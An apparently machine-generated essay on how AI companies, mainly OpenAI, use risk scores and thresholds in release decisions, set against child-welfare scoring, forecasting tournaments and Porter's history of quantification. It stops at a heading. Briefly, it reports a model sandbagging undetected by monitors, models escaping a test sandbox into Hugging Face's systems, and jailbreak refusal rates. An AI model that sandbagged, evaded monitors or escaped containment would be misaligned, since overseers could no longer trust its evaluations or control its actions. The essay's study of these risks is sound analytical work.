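# Numeric risk scores in AI organizations: measurement, dispute settlement and legitimacy

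## What a risk score is and how it reaches a release decision

A risk score is a number, rank or tier that represents how dangerous something is and is used in making a decision. Insurers, banks and nuclear engineers relied on such scores long before AI companies did. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have used them, usually under a safety framework, which is a company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rates its models partly on how much they could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer system. The rating affects whether the company may keep training a model, let its staff use it, or sell it to the public.

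Such scores can be useful in two ways. The first is as measurement. Staff learn something from a well-made test that they did not know about a model, or had wrong, and so make more accurate decisions. The second is in settling disputes. People inside a company disagree about whether a model is safe but eventually have to act, and a cut-off that everybody accepted beforehand lets them stop arguing even if nobody has shown who was right. It also gives the company something to show regulators, journalists and its own doubters, who may then accept that the decision was properly made even if they would have decided differently.

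A risk score can both measure risk and settle disputes. A police breath test measures alcohol fairly well, and the legal limit also ends the roadside argument about whether the driver is fit to drive, though nothing special happens in the body at exactly that limit. But evidence that a score does one of these jobs is not evidence that it does the other. A coin toss can settle a dispute without measuring anything, and even an excellent forecast won't settle one if nobody in the room trusts it.

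### Five kinds of score

The textbook risk score is probability multiplied by severity, or R = p × s. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard, which combines the probability of harm to people with the severity of that harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts put the yearly chance of a released model helping a terrorist group carry out an attack at 1 in 10,000, and the deaths from such an attack at 5,000. The score is 0.5 expected deaths a year. A fault in AI-run traffic lights with a 1 in 10 yearly chance of killing five people gets the same score, though many people would not treat the two risks alike.

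When nobody is willing to put a number on the probability, reviewers can use a risk matrix, which is less precise. It is a grid with words for likelihood down the side, words for severity across the top, and a colour in each cell. If reviewers think a model is "unlikely" to give away working instructions for a pathogen but that the result would be "catastrophic", the risk might fall in an orange cell, which means a senior manager has to sign off.

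The most common kind of risk score in AI is a test result compared with a cut-off. For example, a company might decide that solving 60 of 100 hacking tasks counts as a warning, then test the model on them. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), calls such cut-offs "indicative thresholds".

A risk score can also be a named tier. OpenAI has two, High for abilities that significantly add to existing ways of causing severe harm and Critical for abilities that open up new ones. A tier does not have to come from a measurement. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025), a short Bloomberg item, that the company was then assuming, for planning purposes, that its new models could pose a "high" risk.

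The last kind is a tally of expert opinion. For example, seven of ten virologists might judge that a model's answers would save a beginner months of work. OpenAI describes something close to this in an account of its outside testing, in which specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and give structured input to the company's assessment.

In practice, organizations use one kind of score to produce another. They assign a tier based on test results and expert opinions, then use the tier in place of multiplying probability by severity. OpenAI defines harm as "severe" when thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it gives no figure for probability. Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and what counts as sufficient is a matter of judgement.

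### Validity, reliability and calibration

Three properties matter in judging whether a score measures anything. They are easiest to see in the example of a weather forecaster who announces every evening the percentage chance of rain for the next day.

A rain forecast is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which is the chance of rain where the listeners live. A forecaster whose instruments are on the far side of a mountain range may produce careful numbers for the wrong valley. The forecast is reliable if a second forecaster with the same charts, or the first one looking again, would arrive at the same percentage. It is calibrated if the stated chances match how often it rains, so that it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance.

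None of these properties guarantees the others. A barometer with a stuck needle gives everyone the same reading, so it is perfectly reliable but not valid. If it rains on three days in ten in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every evening is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

For AI risk scores, reliability is the easiest to check, since one can rerun the test or bring in a second rater. Validity is harder to check. A model may answer written virology questions very well, but that doesn't show whether it can guide a beginner through months of failed laboratory work, which is the ability that matters.

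Calibration is almost impossible to check for the worst outcomes. The weather forecaster's predictions can be checked 365 times a year, but suppose a company has released only 50 models, all without a catastrophe. A common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) puts the upper end of the 95% confidence range at about 6% per release, so the clean record is still consistent with a risk that hardly anyone would accept. The rule also assumes that the releases are alike, when each model is more capable than the last. Most AI risk scores can't be checked for calibration at all, because they state no probability. A rating of "high" doesn't specify how often anything will happen, so no run of events could show it to be badly calibrated.

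### From a test to a tier at OpenAI

OpenAI's path from test to release dates from a beta version of the framework, published in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). The April 2025 version sets out the full path, and people can disagree at every step.

People can disagree about what to test before any test runs. OpenAI keeps a short list of "Tracked Categories", currently biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. One of the five criteria a danger must meet to get on the list is that the company can measure it. Some dangers that it cannot yet measure rigorously go on a second list for further research, including a model's ability to act for long stretches without human direction and its ability to undermine the safeguards around it. This is sensible, because a threshold is of little use without a test. Still, an employee who thinks the worst danger is one that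 is hard to measure has to persuade the company before scoring starts, because the scores will not cover that danger.

The tests come in two forms. "Scalable evaluations" are automated and practical to run on every model the framework covers, and they have indicative thresholds set in advance. "Deep dives" are slower and may involve experts attacking the model by hand, outside evaluators examining it, or volunteers trying to use it in a real laboratory. OpenAI describes the automated tests as proxies for the ability that matters, and one purpose of the deep dives is to check whether those proxies are valid, in the sense used above.

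The next point of dispute is how hard testers should try to get a model's best performance, which the field calls elicitation. A model's score depends heavily on this effort. OpenAI's policy is to use the strongest settings, a variant of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the world. So if a model solves 55 tasks against a cut-off of 60, one engineer can call that a pass and another can say that a further week of work would have found the missing five, and the score alone is not enough to settle the disagreement.

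A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The framework calls for either finding a way of testing that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper bound in place of the measured score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model could strategically underperform without its monitors detecting it, at least when testers pushed it to evade them.

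The automated results, with notes on how to read them, go into a Capabilities Report. This report was previously called the "Preparedness Scorecard", according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive.

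Here people can disagree about where the line lies, both over the wording of the threshold and over the test score chosen to represent it. The High tier for biology, for example, depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help to novices, and somebody has to decide which score represents that. A colleague may accept the wording and reject the score, or the other way round.

They can also disagree about what a result means. OpenAI tells the SAG to use "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. The company suspected that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws.

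The rules let a low score settle a review more easily than a high one. If a model stays under the indicative thresholds, the SAG may conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability and recommend no further action. If the model exceeds them, nothing follows automatically, since the SAG can still ask for more evidence or judge that the test was misleading. This is a problem if the tests tend to underestimate ability. OpenAI's own view that elicitation gives a lower bound suggests that they may, though the company says it allows for this in its assessments.

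### Who decides on release

For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to a protection, gives evidence of how well each protection works, and estimates the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions. When deciding, it also considers the baseline risk that comparable models from other companies already create.

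The numbers from this step are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests with cyber "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but whether it is enough depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each try were independent and had the same odds, someone with twenty tries would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers, such as classifiers and account monitoring, meant to catch people who keep trying. Colleagues can still cite the 91.5% as a reason for either worry or satisfaction.

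The SAG only recommends. Under the 2025 framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also act without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster", in the framework's word. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced it as an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter. The committee can demand reports and review leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

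No score on this path releases or stops a model by itself. A person with authority always makes that decision, and when colleagues cannot agree, the chair, the chief executive or the board settles the dispute. But the scores change what those people have to deal with. Once the SAG finds that a model has crossed the High threshold, nobody can release it under the framework without a Safeguards Report. Leadership can still overrule the SAG, but it has to do so on the record. The company has promised to publish its reasons for each major release, with redactions where it thinks them necessary, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation.

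### Changes up to November 2026

The April 2025 path to a release decision still applies, but OpenAI has supplemented it considerably. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses new legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the new framework.

In July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risk, at the end of that month. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper and OpenAI agree that separate leaders are now responsible for biological risk and cyber risk. OpenAI says that these leaders all report to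 its head of safety. This arrangement may matter for the scores, because "High" in biology and "High" in cybersecurity are comparable only if someone keeps the two standards consistent.

OpenAI's 2025 rules concentrated on checks just before release, with earlier checks mainly for models at the Critical tier. On 18 August 2026, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed to go beyond its current framework and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. By September it had added an alignment evaluation that could block Astra-class models from internal use. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. A full "safety case", a written argument from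 evidence that a system is safe enough, was still an aspiration.

This process depends on staff who are willing to object. In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the board committee and the SAG in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the handling of their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly. This is one side's view in a personnel dispute. If it is right, some objections will not reach the SAG, and tests cannot replace them. In November, OpenAI brought in assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who work inside the company under a protocol that includes a procedure for disputes (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

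OpenAI published the fullest restatement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model must now pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves from one stage to the next. If the evidence falls short, the company may halt training or hold back a release. The SAG may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. The site also reports that any employee can propose making public an incident in which a safeguard failed, and that the SAG decides if staff disagree.

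## Ending a dispute and finding out who was right

When OpenAI's staff disagree about whether to make an incident public, the Safety Advisory Group decides, which ends the disagreement for practical purposes even if nobody changes their mind. A disagreement can also end because a new test shows that one side was wrong. The two endings may look alike from outside, since people go back to work either way, but the company has learned something only if there was a new test.

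In a chapter of Engelhardt and Caplan's *Scientific controversies* (1987), the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished three ways a scientific controversy can end. It ends in *resolution* when the scientists come to agree because of evidence and argument. It ends in *closure* when something else stops it, such as a government ruling or the loss of research funds. It ends in *abandonment* when the people involved lose interest, retire or die, and leave the question open.

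Two terms are enough for risk scores. *Settlement* means that a dispute ends in a decision people act on, whether or not anyone has learned who was right. *Resolution* means that a dispute ends because evidence or argument showed which side was right. McMullin's term "closure" roughly means settlement without resolution. In a company, abandonment often also settles a dispute without resolving it. For example, if the one engineer who objects to a release gives up and changes teams, the release goes ahead.

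The Spanish-language paper *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* uses the sweetener saccharin as its case study of how controversies end. The dispute over saccharin was settled more than twenty years before it was resolved. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban because rats that ate large amounts of saccharin had developed bladder tumours. Congress suspended the ban, required a warning label instead and asked for more research. That settled what shops could sell, although nobody yet knew whether saccharin gave people cancer. Later research traced the tumours to a process in rats that does not seem to happen in humans. In 2000 the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress dropped the label.

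### Coin tosses, thermometers and verdicts

Suppose two engineers cannot agree whether to release a minor update on Friday or Monday, so they toss a coin. The toss ends the dispute, though neither thinks it showed which day was better. It works because they both agreed to it beforehand and the choice of day matters little. They would not toss a coin over whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because that question has a true answer and they could investigate it further.

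Suppose two parents disagree about whether their child has a fever, and the thermometer reads 39.5°C. The reading shows which parent was right, and it ends that dispute because both of them trust the thermometer. They may still disagree about whether to drive to the hospital tonight. Risk scores often leave similar disagreements unresolved. Colleagues can accept that a model solved 55 of 100 hacking tasks and still disagree about how much danger the public should have to bear.

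A court verdict is partly a way of ending a dispute and partly a way of finding out who was right. A trial uses witnesses, cross-examination and rules of evidence to establish what happened. But the court has to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, so the law sets in advance who loses if doubt remains. In a criminal trial the prosecution loses. Everyone then has to act on the acquittal, even though it may mean only that the prosecutors could not prove their case.

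A release review is more like a trial than a coin toss or a thermometer reading. The reviewers look at real evidence, but they must decide by a deadline whether it is good enough, so it matters a lot which side loses when doubt remains. At OpenAI, a low score can end a review, which puts much of the burden of proof on whoever still thinks the model is dangerous.

The last case is a score that is accurate but ignored. Imagine hospital software that accurately predicts which patients will get worse overnight, but nobody looks at the screen. A statistician could check the records a year later and show that the software was right. At the time, though, it settled no arguments between doctors, and it resolved none either, because evidence can't resolve a dispute until the people involved take it in.

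### Why organizations collect information they do not use

An organization that pays for a score and ignores it seems to be wasting its money. *Information in organizations as signal and symbol* (Feldman and March, 1981) offers an explanation. Feldman and March observed that organizations collect information and leave it unread, ask for more before using what they have, and gather some of it after making the decision it is supposed to support. This conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice, in which people look for information only when it might improve a decision by more than it costs to get.

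Part of their explanation is that information works as a signal. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a decision was good, but they can see whether the people who made it commissioned studies and held reviews. In the management blog Eight to Late's (2012) account of the argument, the amount of information comes to stand for the decision-maker's competence.

This could explain why a company runs a long series of safety tests, none of which changes a release. But Feldman and March also gave more innocent reasons. Organizations often watch their surroundings for surprises with no particular decision in mind, much as people read a newspaper. A safety team that tests every model for an ability it doesn't expect to find may be doing this. Most of its results will change nothing even if the testing is well worth the money, so an unused result is weak evidence that the test was for show.

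### How to tell what a score is for

Motives are hard to see, but someone with access to an organization's records can ask four questions about how it uses a score.

If a company sets its cut-off at 60 solved tasks before seeing the result and the model then solves 55, people on both sides of the dispute have some reason to accept the outcome. If the model solves 63 and the company then raises the cut-off to 70, people probably made the decision on grounds other than the score. There can be good reasons to move a cut-off, such as discovering faulty test questions, but it is worth checking whether anyone also looks for faulty questions when a model scores below the cut-off.

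A score influenced a decision only if a different score would have changed it. If a company would have released a model whether it solved 40, 60 or 80 tasks, the score had no influence. A single decision rarely reveals this, because nobody sees what would have happened with another score. Over many decisions, it shows up as a statistical link between scores and choices, or the lack of one. Written rules also help, because they commit the company in advance to how it will act on a given score. When a score is far from the threshold, however, the fact that a slightly different score would have led to the same decision doesn't suggest that the company ignored it. For example, a model that solves 3 tasks out of 100 would also have passed with 10.

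To find out who was right, someone has to compare the score with what later happened. Fortunately, there is very little to compare with for the worst harms, but lesser events can be informative. If testers judge that a model can't break into a certain kind of system, and two months later a customer uses it to break into one, someone should find out why the test missed it.

A team that wants the truth will scrutinize a welcome result about as much as an unwelcome one. OpenAI was careful to retest Astra after a suspiciously perfect score, but that result was alarming. Retesting a reassuring result with the same care would be stronger evidence of good measurement.

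The coin toss does perfectly on the questions about cut-offs and influence, because the engineers fixed the rule before they tossed and tails instead of heads would have changed the decision. But nobody checks afterwards whether Friday was the right day, and no evidence about Friday could change how the coin lands. A fixed cut-off that controls decisions therefore shows only that a score settles disputes by a rule. Finding out whether the score also measures something requires looking at whether people check it against outcomes and how they respond to contrary evidence.

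### Whether settlement without resolution is a fault

A company can legitimately end a dispute without finding out who was right, and sometimes it has to. If it waits for everyone to agree, it may wait forever, and waiting is also a decision. If a new model could find security flaws in hospital software, for example, hospitals go without the repairs for as long as the argument lasts. Some disputes depend on evidence that won't exist for years, and others are about values, so no amount of evidence would resolve them.

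Following a rule everybody accepted beforehand is a better way to end a dispute than letting the most senior or most stubborn person win. A junior employee can cite the rule, and colleagues who lose under a procedure they thought fair have a reason to keep cooperating, which they might not have if the chief executive had simply announced the answer.

People tend to stop investigating a question once the dispute over it ends. This does little harm if a good test resolved the question, but if a deadline ended the dispute, somebody should keep working on the question even though it is no longer on the agenda. A score can make this worse by hiding how the dispute ended. Someone who reads on a summary page that a model is "below High" can't tell whether all the experts agreed or whether they split six to five and the chair decided.

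The employees who accept the procedure also don't bear most of the risk. Even if every employee thinks the procedure is fair, that doesn't make it fair to the people outside who could be harmed. Two engineers may toss a coin to settle a dispute about their own weekend, but they have no right to decide a stranger's safety that way.

Ending a dispute without resolving it is easier to justify when the organization can reverse the decision later. Congress's settlement on saccharin was reasonable because it could be undone and came with a demand for more research. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) thousands of people have downloaded, so a deadline is a much worse reason to end a dispute about releasing weights. Settling without resolution seems to be a fault only when an organization presents the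 settlement as a finding, or stops looking for the answer to a question that still matters.

### Child welfare workers who kept their own view

A number often can't be relied on to settle a dispute. Child protection offices in the United States have to decide quickly which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and many now use software that computes a risk score from a family's records. Part of the attraction is what the historian Theodore Porter called mechanical objectivity, which means following explicit rules so that personal judgement seems to play no part.

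Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied what workers in Douglas County, Colorado, said when they saw a machine-generated risk score. The county randomly assigned its screening teams to work with or without the score and filmed 52 of their meetings. The researchers could use 41 of the recordings, which cover 207 reports. The software used 460 predictors to score each child from 1 to 20 for the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. That chance was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. Teams with the score discussed the report first, then looked at the score and made a final decision.

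The researchers found only two decisions that a high score changed. In one, a score of 16 made a team look again at a child's unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a worker uneasy about closing a report of sexual abuse, and the team passed it to colleagues who already had an open case on the child.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical link between scores and decisions. In their logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no choice to a number, each extra point on the score was associated with about 2% lower odds of an investigation, well within the margin of error (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). But that margin is wide enough that a ten-point difference in score could still be associated with roughly half or double the odds. The transcripts are better evidence, because the workers explain in them why they are not changing their minds.

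The workers examined scores more closely when they disliked them. When a score matched the team's view, they said so and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question it. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated people. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score conflicted with the team's view, the workers looked for something wrong with the software. They suspected that it gave too much weight to old cases or to alcohol, or complained that it didn't account for the family already having a social worker. One team closed a report with a score of 19, reasoning that the family's problems were in the past.

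This is a clear example of people judging evidence against their views more harshly than evidence for them. Still, some of the objections were correct. The software used no information from the new report, so the score couldn't reflect an injury from the day before. It also predicted removal from home within two years, not whether someone should visit the family this week. The workers therefore had a legitimate reason to set the score aside, apart from any reluctance to admit a mistake.

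Nobody had fixed a cut-off. The screen showed the removal rate for each score, so a team could have agreed to visit any child with more than, say, a 10% chance of removal. The researchers saw nobody reason this way. Without an agreed cut-off, workers had to interpret a score of 12 alongside everything else they knew. In one meeting, though, the workers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to close a report "because of the score", so the score mattered to them at least as something they might have to answer for.

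The Douglas County evidence comes from one place, where the software was new and workers knew that researchers were filming them. Results elsewhere are more encouraging. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment with a similar 20-point score, which workers were free to ignore and consulted in at least 73% of decisions. Access to the score reduced children's later hospitalizations for conditions that commonly go with maltreatment. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) covers 121 counties in eight states and reports a smaller change, about a 1% drop in confirmed maltreatment among children the authorities investigated. That drop could mean fewer false alarms or more missed cases.

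The hospital result is the most important of these for judging whether a score is useful, because it compares what happened to children with and without the score. Whether workers follow the score is a much poorer guide, because a score may improve decisions even if workers never defer to it in a disagreement. For example, it may lead a team to think a little longer about a family they would otherwise have passed over.

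### Forecasters who stayed far apart

The workers in Colorado spent about twelve minutes on each report and knew little about how the software worked. Numbers might work better among people who like them and have months to argue about them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried this in 2022. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting by 169 people, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods. The organizers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

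By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 12%, and of human extinction from AI at 3%. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

They suggest that participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and that this was easier because nobody would prove them wrong for decades. Their evidence is that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. This fits their explanation but doesn't strongly support it, because someone who honestly thinks the danger will come only with much more capable systems would make the same forecasts.

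Some readers thought the superforecasters had not spent enough time on the arguments. The institute therefore ran a second project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project brought together eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were very concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views.

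The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

After two months, the concerned group's median forecast was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Forecasts moved little, and argument doesn't explain all of that movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

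Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

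A worked example from the same report shows why the answer to even a good question usually changes an estimate so little. A concerned person starts with an estimate of 25% and gives a reassuring event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). So the person should expect an 80% chance that the estimate will move by less than five points, and away from the sceptics.

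The organizers chose this small group because its members disagreed, so we can't infer from it how often argument changes minds in general. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way, reports more mixed results. About 34% said that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

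The numbers were still useful because they showed where the two groups disagreed. Both thought that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40%, that AI would do humanity very severe harm at some point in the next thousand years. But they differed enormously over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. They might never have found this out if they had argued only over whether AI was "a serious risk".

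The two groups might also have been able to agree on policy while their probabilities stayed far apart. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. The sceptics' median for a disaster of roughly that size was 1% and the other group's was 32%, so both groups could have supported the same policy if other sceptics shared this view.

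Checking forecasts against events is the obvious way to find out whose numbers to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend.

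Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. This is some evidence in the experts' favor, but it comes from only four questions about overlapping abilities. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. Experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which happened to be closer to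 the truth for AI.

The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risk were all close to zero. So a record of good predictions, which is the best reason to trust a forecaster on most subjects, does not yet help anyone choose between the estimates of 0.12% and 20%. The next large group of tournament questions comes due in 2030, and AI companies will have to make many release decisions before then.

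## Why people whose judgement is doubted turn to numbers

Organizations keep asking for numbers, even though the forecasters in the tournament barely changed one another's views and the child welfare teams in Colorado mostly kept to their own view whatever the score. The historian Theodore Porter argues that outsiders ask for numbers because they don't trust the experts' judgement, and that the experts agree because they are too weak to refuse. His explanation doesn't require the numbers to be persuasive or even accurate.

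Porter made this case in *Trust in Numbers* (2020), which first came out in 1995. Wise, Morgan and colleagues, in *Ted's Numbers*, a volume marking his retirement, call the thesis "thoroughly counterintuitive", since one might expect governments to rely on numbers when their civil servants are strong and expert. The argument has four steps:

1. Experts prefer to use their own discretion.
2. Outsiders who distrust the experts demand rules.
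3. Numbers that come from fixed rules look impersonal.
4. So rigid quantification grows where experts are weak and exposed, which need not be where knowledge is strongest.

Porter bases his claim that experts prefer discretion on how professionals behave when nobody is challenging them. In conversations with Florin, begun in 2017 for the magazine Triple Canopy, he said that such professionals adjust their methods and make exceptions where these seem necessary. A good doctor does this with an unusual patient.

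When an expert makes an exception, an outsider can't tell whether the reason was skill or favouritism. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, uses income tax as an example. Nobody has found a formula for each person's fair share. If the state asked people to contribute what they thought was fair, they would dwell on their hardships and pay too little. Expert officials might set each bill better than the rules do, but taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So the state writes many volumes of rules.

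Porter calls the appeal of such rules mechanical objectivity. If an engineer just says that a dam isn't worth building, people can ask who paid for that opinion, but a calculation that the benefits are 0.9 times the costs seems like an answer anybody would have reached. *The Challenge of Quantification* (Di Fiore, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues, 2022) quotes Porter's remark that objectivity "lends authority to officials who have very little of their own". It adds that disputing a number usually takes another number, which ordinary citizens seldom have the means to produce.

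Porter uses distrust to explain why accountants gave up the right to say what the numbers mean. He doesn't need it to explain why they use numbers at all, since anyone who deals with money will use them. He also doesn't think that numbers are false if distrust produced them.

### Actuaries, accountants and army engineers

An actuary works out what a life insurer should charge and how much money it needs to pay future claims. In 1853 a committee of the British Parliament investigated the insurers and asked how accurate their financial reports were. One witness, Samuel Ingall, replied that the best security was character. According to Hagendijk, who reviewed Porter's book and its reception, the actuaries successfully resisted pressure to state the criteria behind their decisions. Their journal reprinted the committee's findings as *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*,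 with a note calling it gratifying that the recommendations closely matched the actuaries' resolutions.

The actuaries are a good test of the theory because they were mathematical experts. They refused a set of rules that would let people without their training check their decisions.

American accountants lost a similar fight. In the 1920s and 1930s some of their leaders argued that figures alone often mislead investors, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public should rely on professional judgement. Government regulators wanted standard categories, partly because they feared investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The profession had to set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Porter points out that legal accounts can still be thoroughly misleading. An accountant who thinks a company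 is close to bankruptcy despite a healthy balance sheet generally doesn't say so in the printed accounts.

Porter attributes the difference to the accountants' weaker position. But he also suggests defining an "elite" as people who are entitled to use discretion in public matters. That definition makes it trivially true that elites have discretion, so the theory needs a sign of strength that is visible before the dispute over rules begins. French state engineers in the nineteenth century also faced pressure to replace their judgement with rules, and they also resisted it successfully. In Hagendijk's summary, Porter credits their position as a professional elite inside a centralized state. That position is such a sign, because a historian can establish it without knowing how the dispute ended.

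What happened to the accountants also has a simpler explanation. An investor choosing between two companies needs figures that mean the same thing in both sets of accounts, and accountants who each rely on their own judgement can't guarantee that, however honest they are. Regulators might therefore have wanted standard categories even if they had trusted every accountant.

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built flood defences and waterways, gives the theory a better test because its methods changed over time. For years it could be relaxed about its calculations because the congressmen who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and asked few hard questions. Then a 1936 flood control act required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction.

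The law caused no abrupt change. According to Porter, the Corps had to spell out its methods mainly because opponents attacked them. Electricity companies disliked public dams that generated power, and railways disliked canals that competed for their freight. Both sent people to congressional hearings to ask how the Corps had sampled its data, forecast the traffic on a waterway and chosen its interest rates. They won few of these disputes but made it much harder for the Corps to rely on its engineers' discretion.

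The choice of interest rate alone can decide whether a project's benefits exceed its costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dam costs $10 million and brings benefits of $500,000 a year for 50 years. At an interest rate of 3%, those benefits are worth about $12.9 million today, so the ratio of benefits to costs is 1.29 and the dam passes. At 5%, they are worth about $9.1 million, so the ratio is 0.91 and the dam fails.

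The worst fight was over a dam on the Kings River in California. The Corps wanted to build it for flood control, and the rival Bureau of Reclamation wanted it for irrigation. A presidential directive gave the job to whichever agency's purpose brought the larger benefits, but the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. The agencies couldn't use the numbers to settle the dispute because they hadn't agreed beforehand on how to calculate them. Afterwards officials pushed for uniform methods across the agencies, increasingly with the help of academic economists.

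I take no more from the case than its timing allows: the methods became stricter as the opponents became stronger.

The engineers' knowledge of rivers presumably changed much less over those years, which fits Porter's theory. But the 1936 act also brought far more money into water control, which would have given even a trusting Congress reason to calculate more carefully.

### Protection from blame

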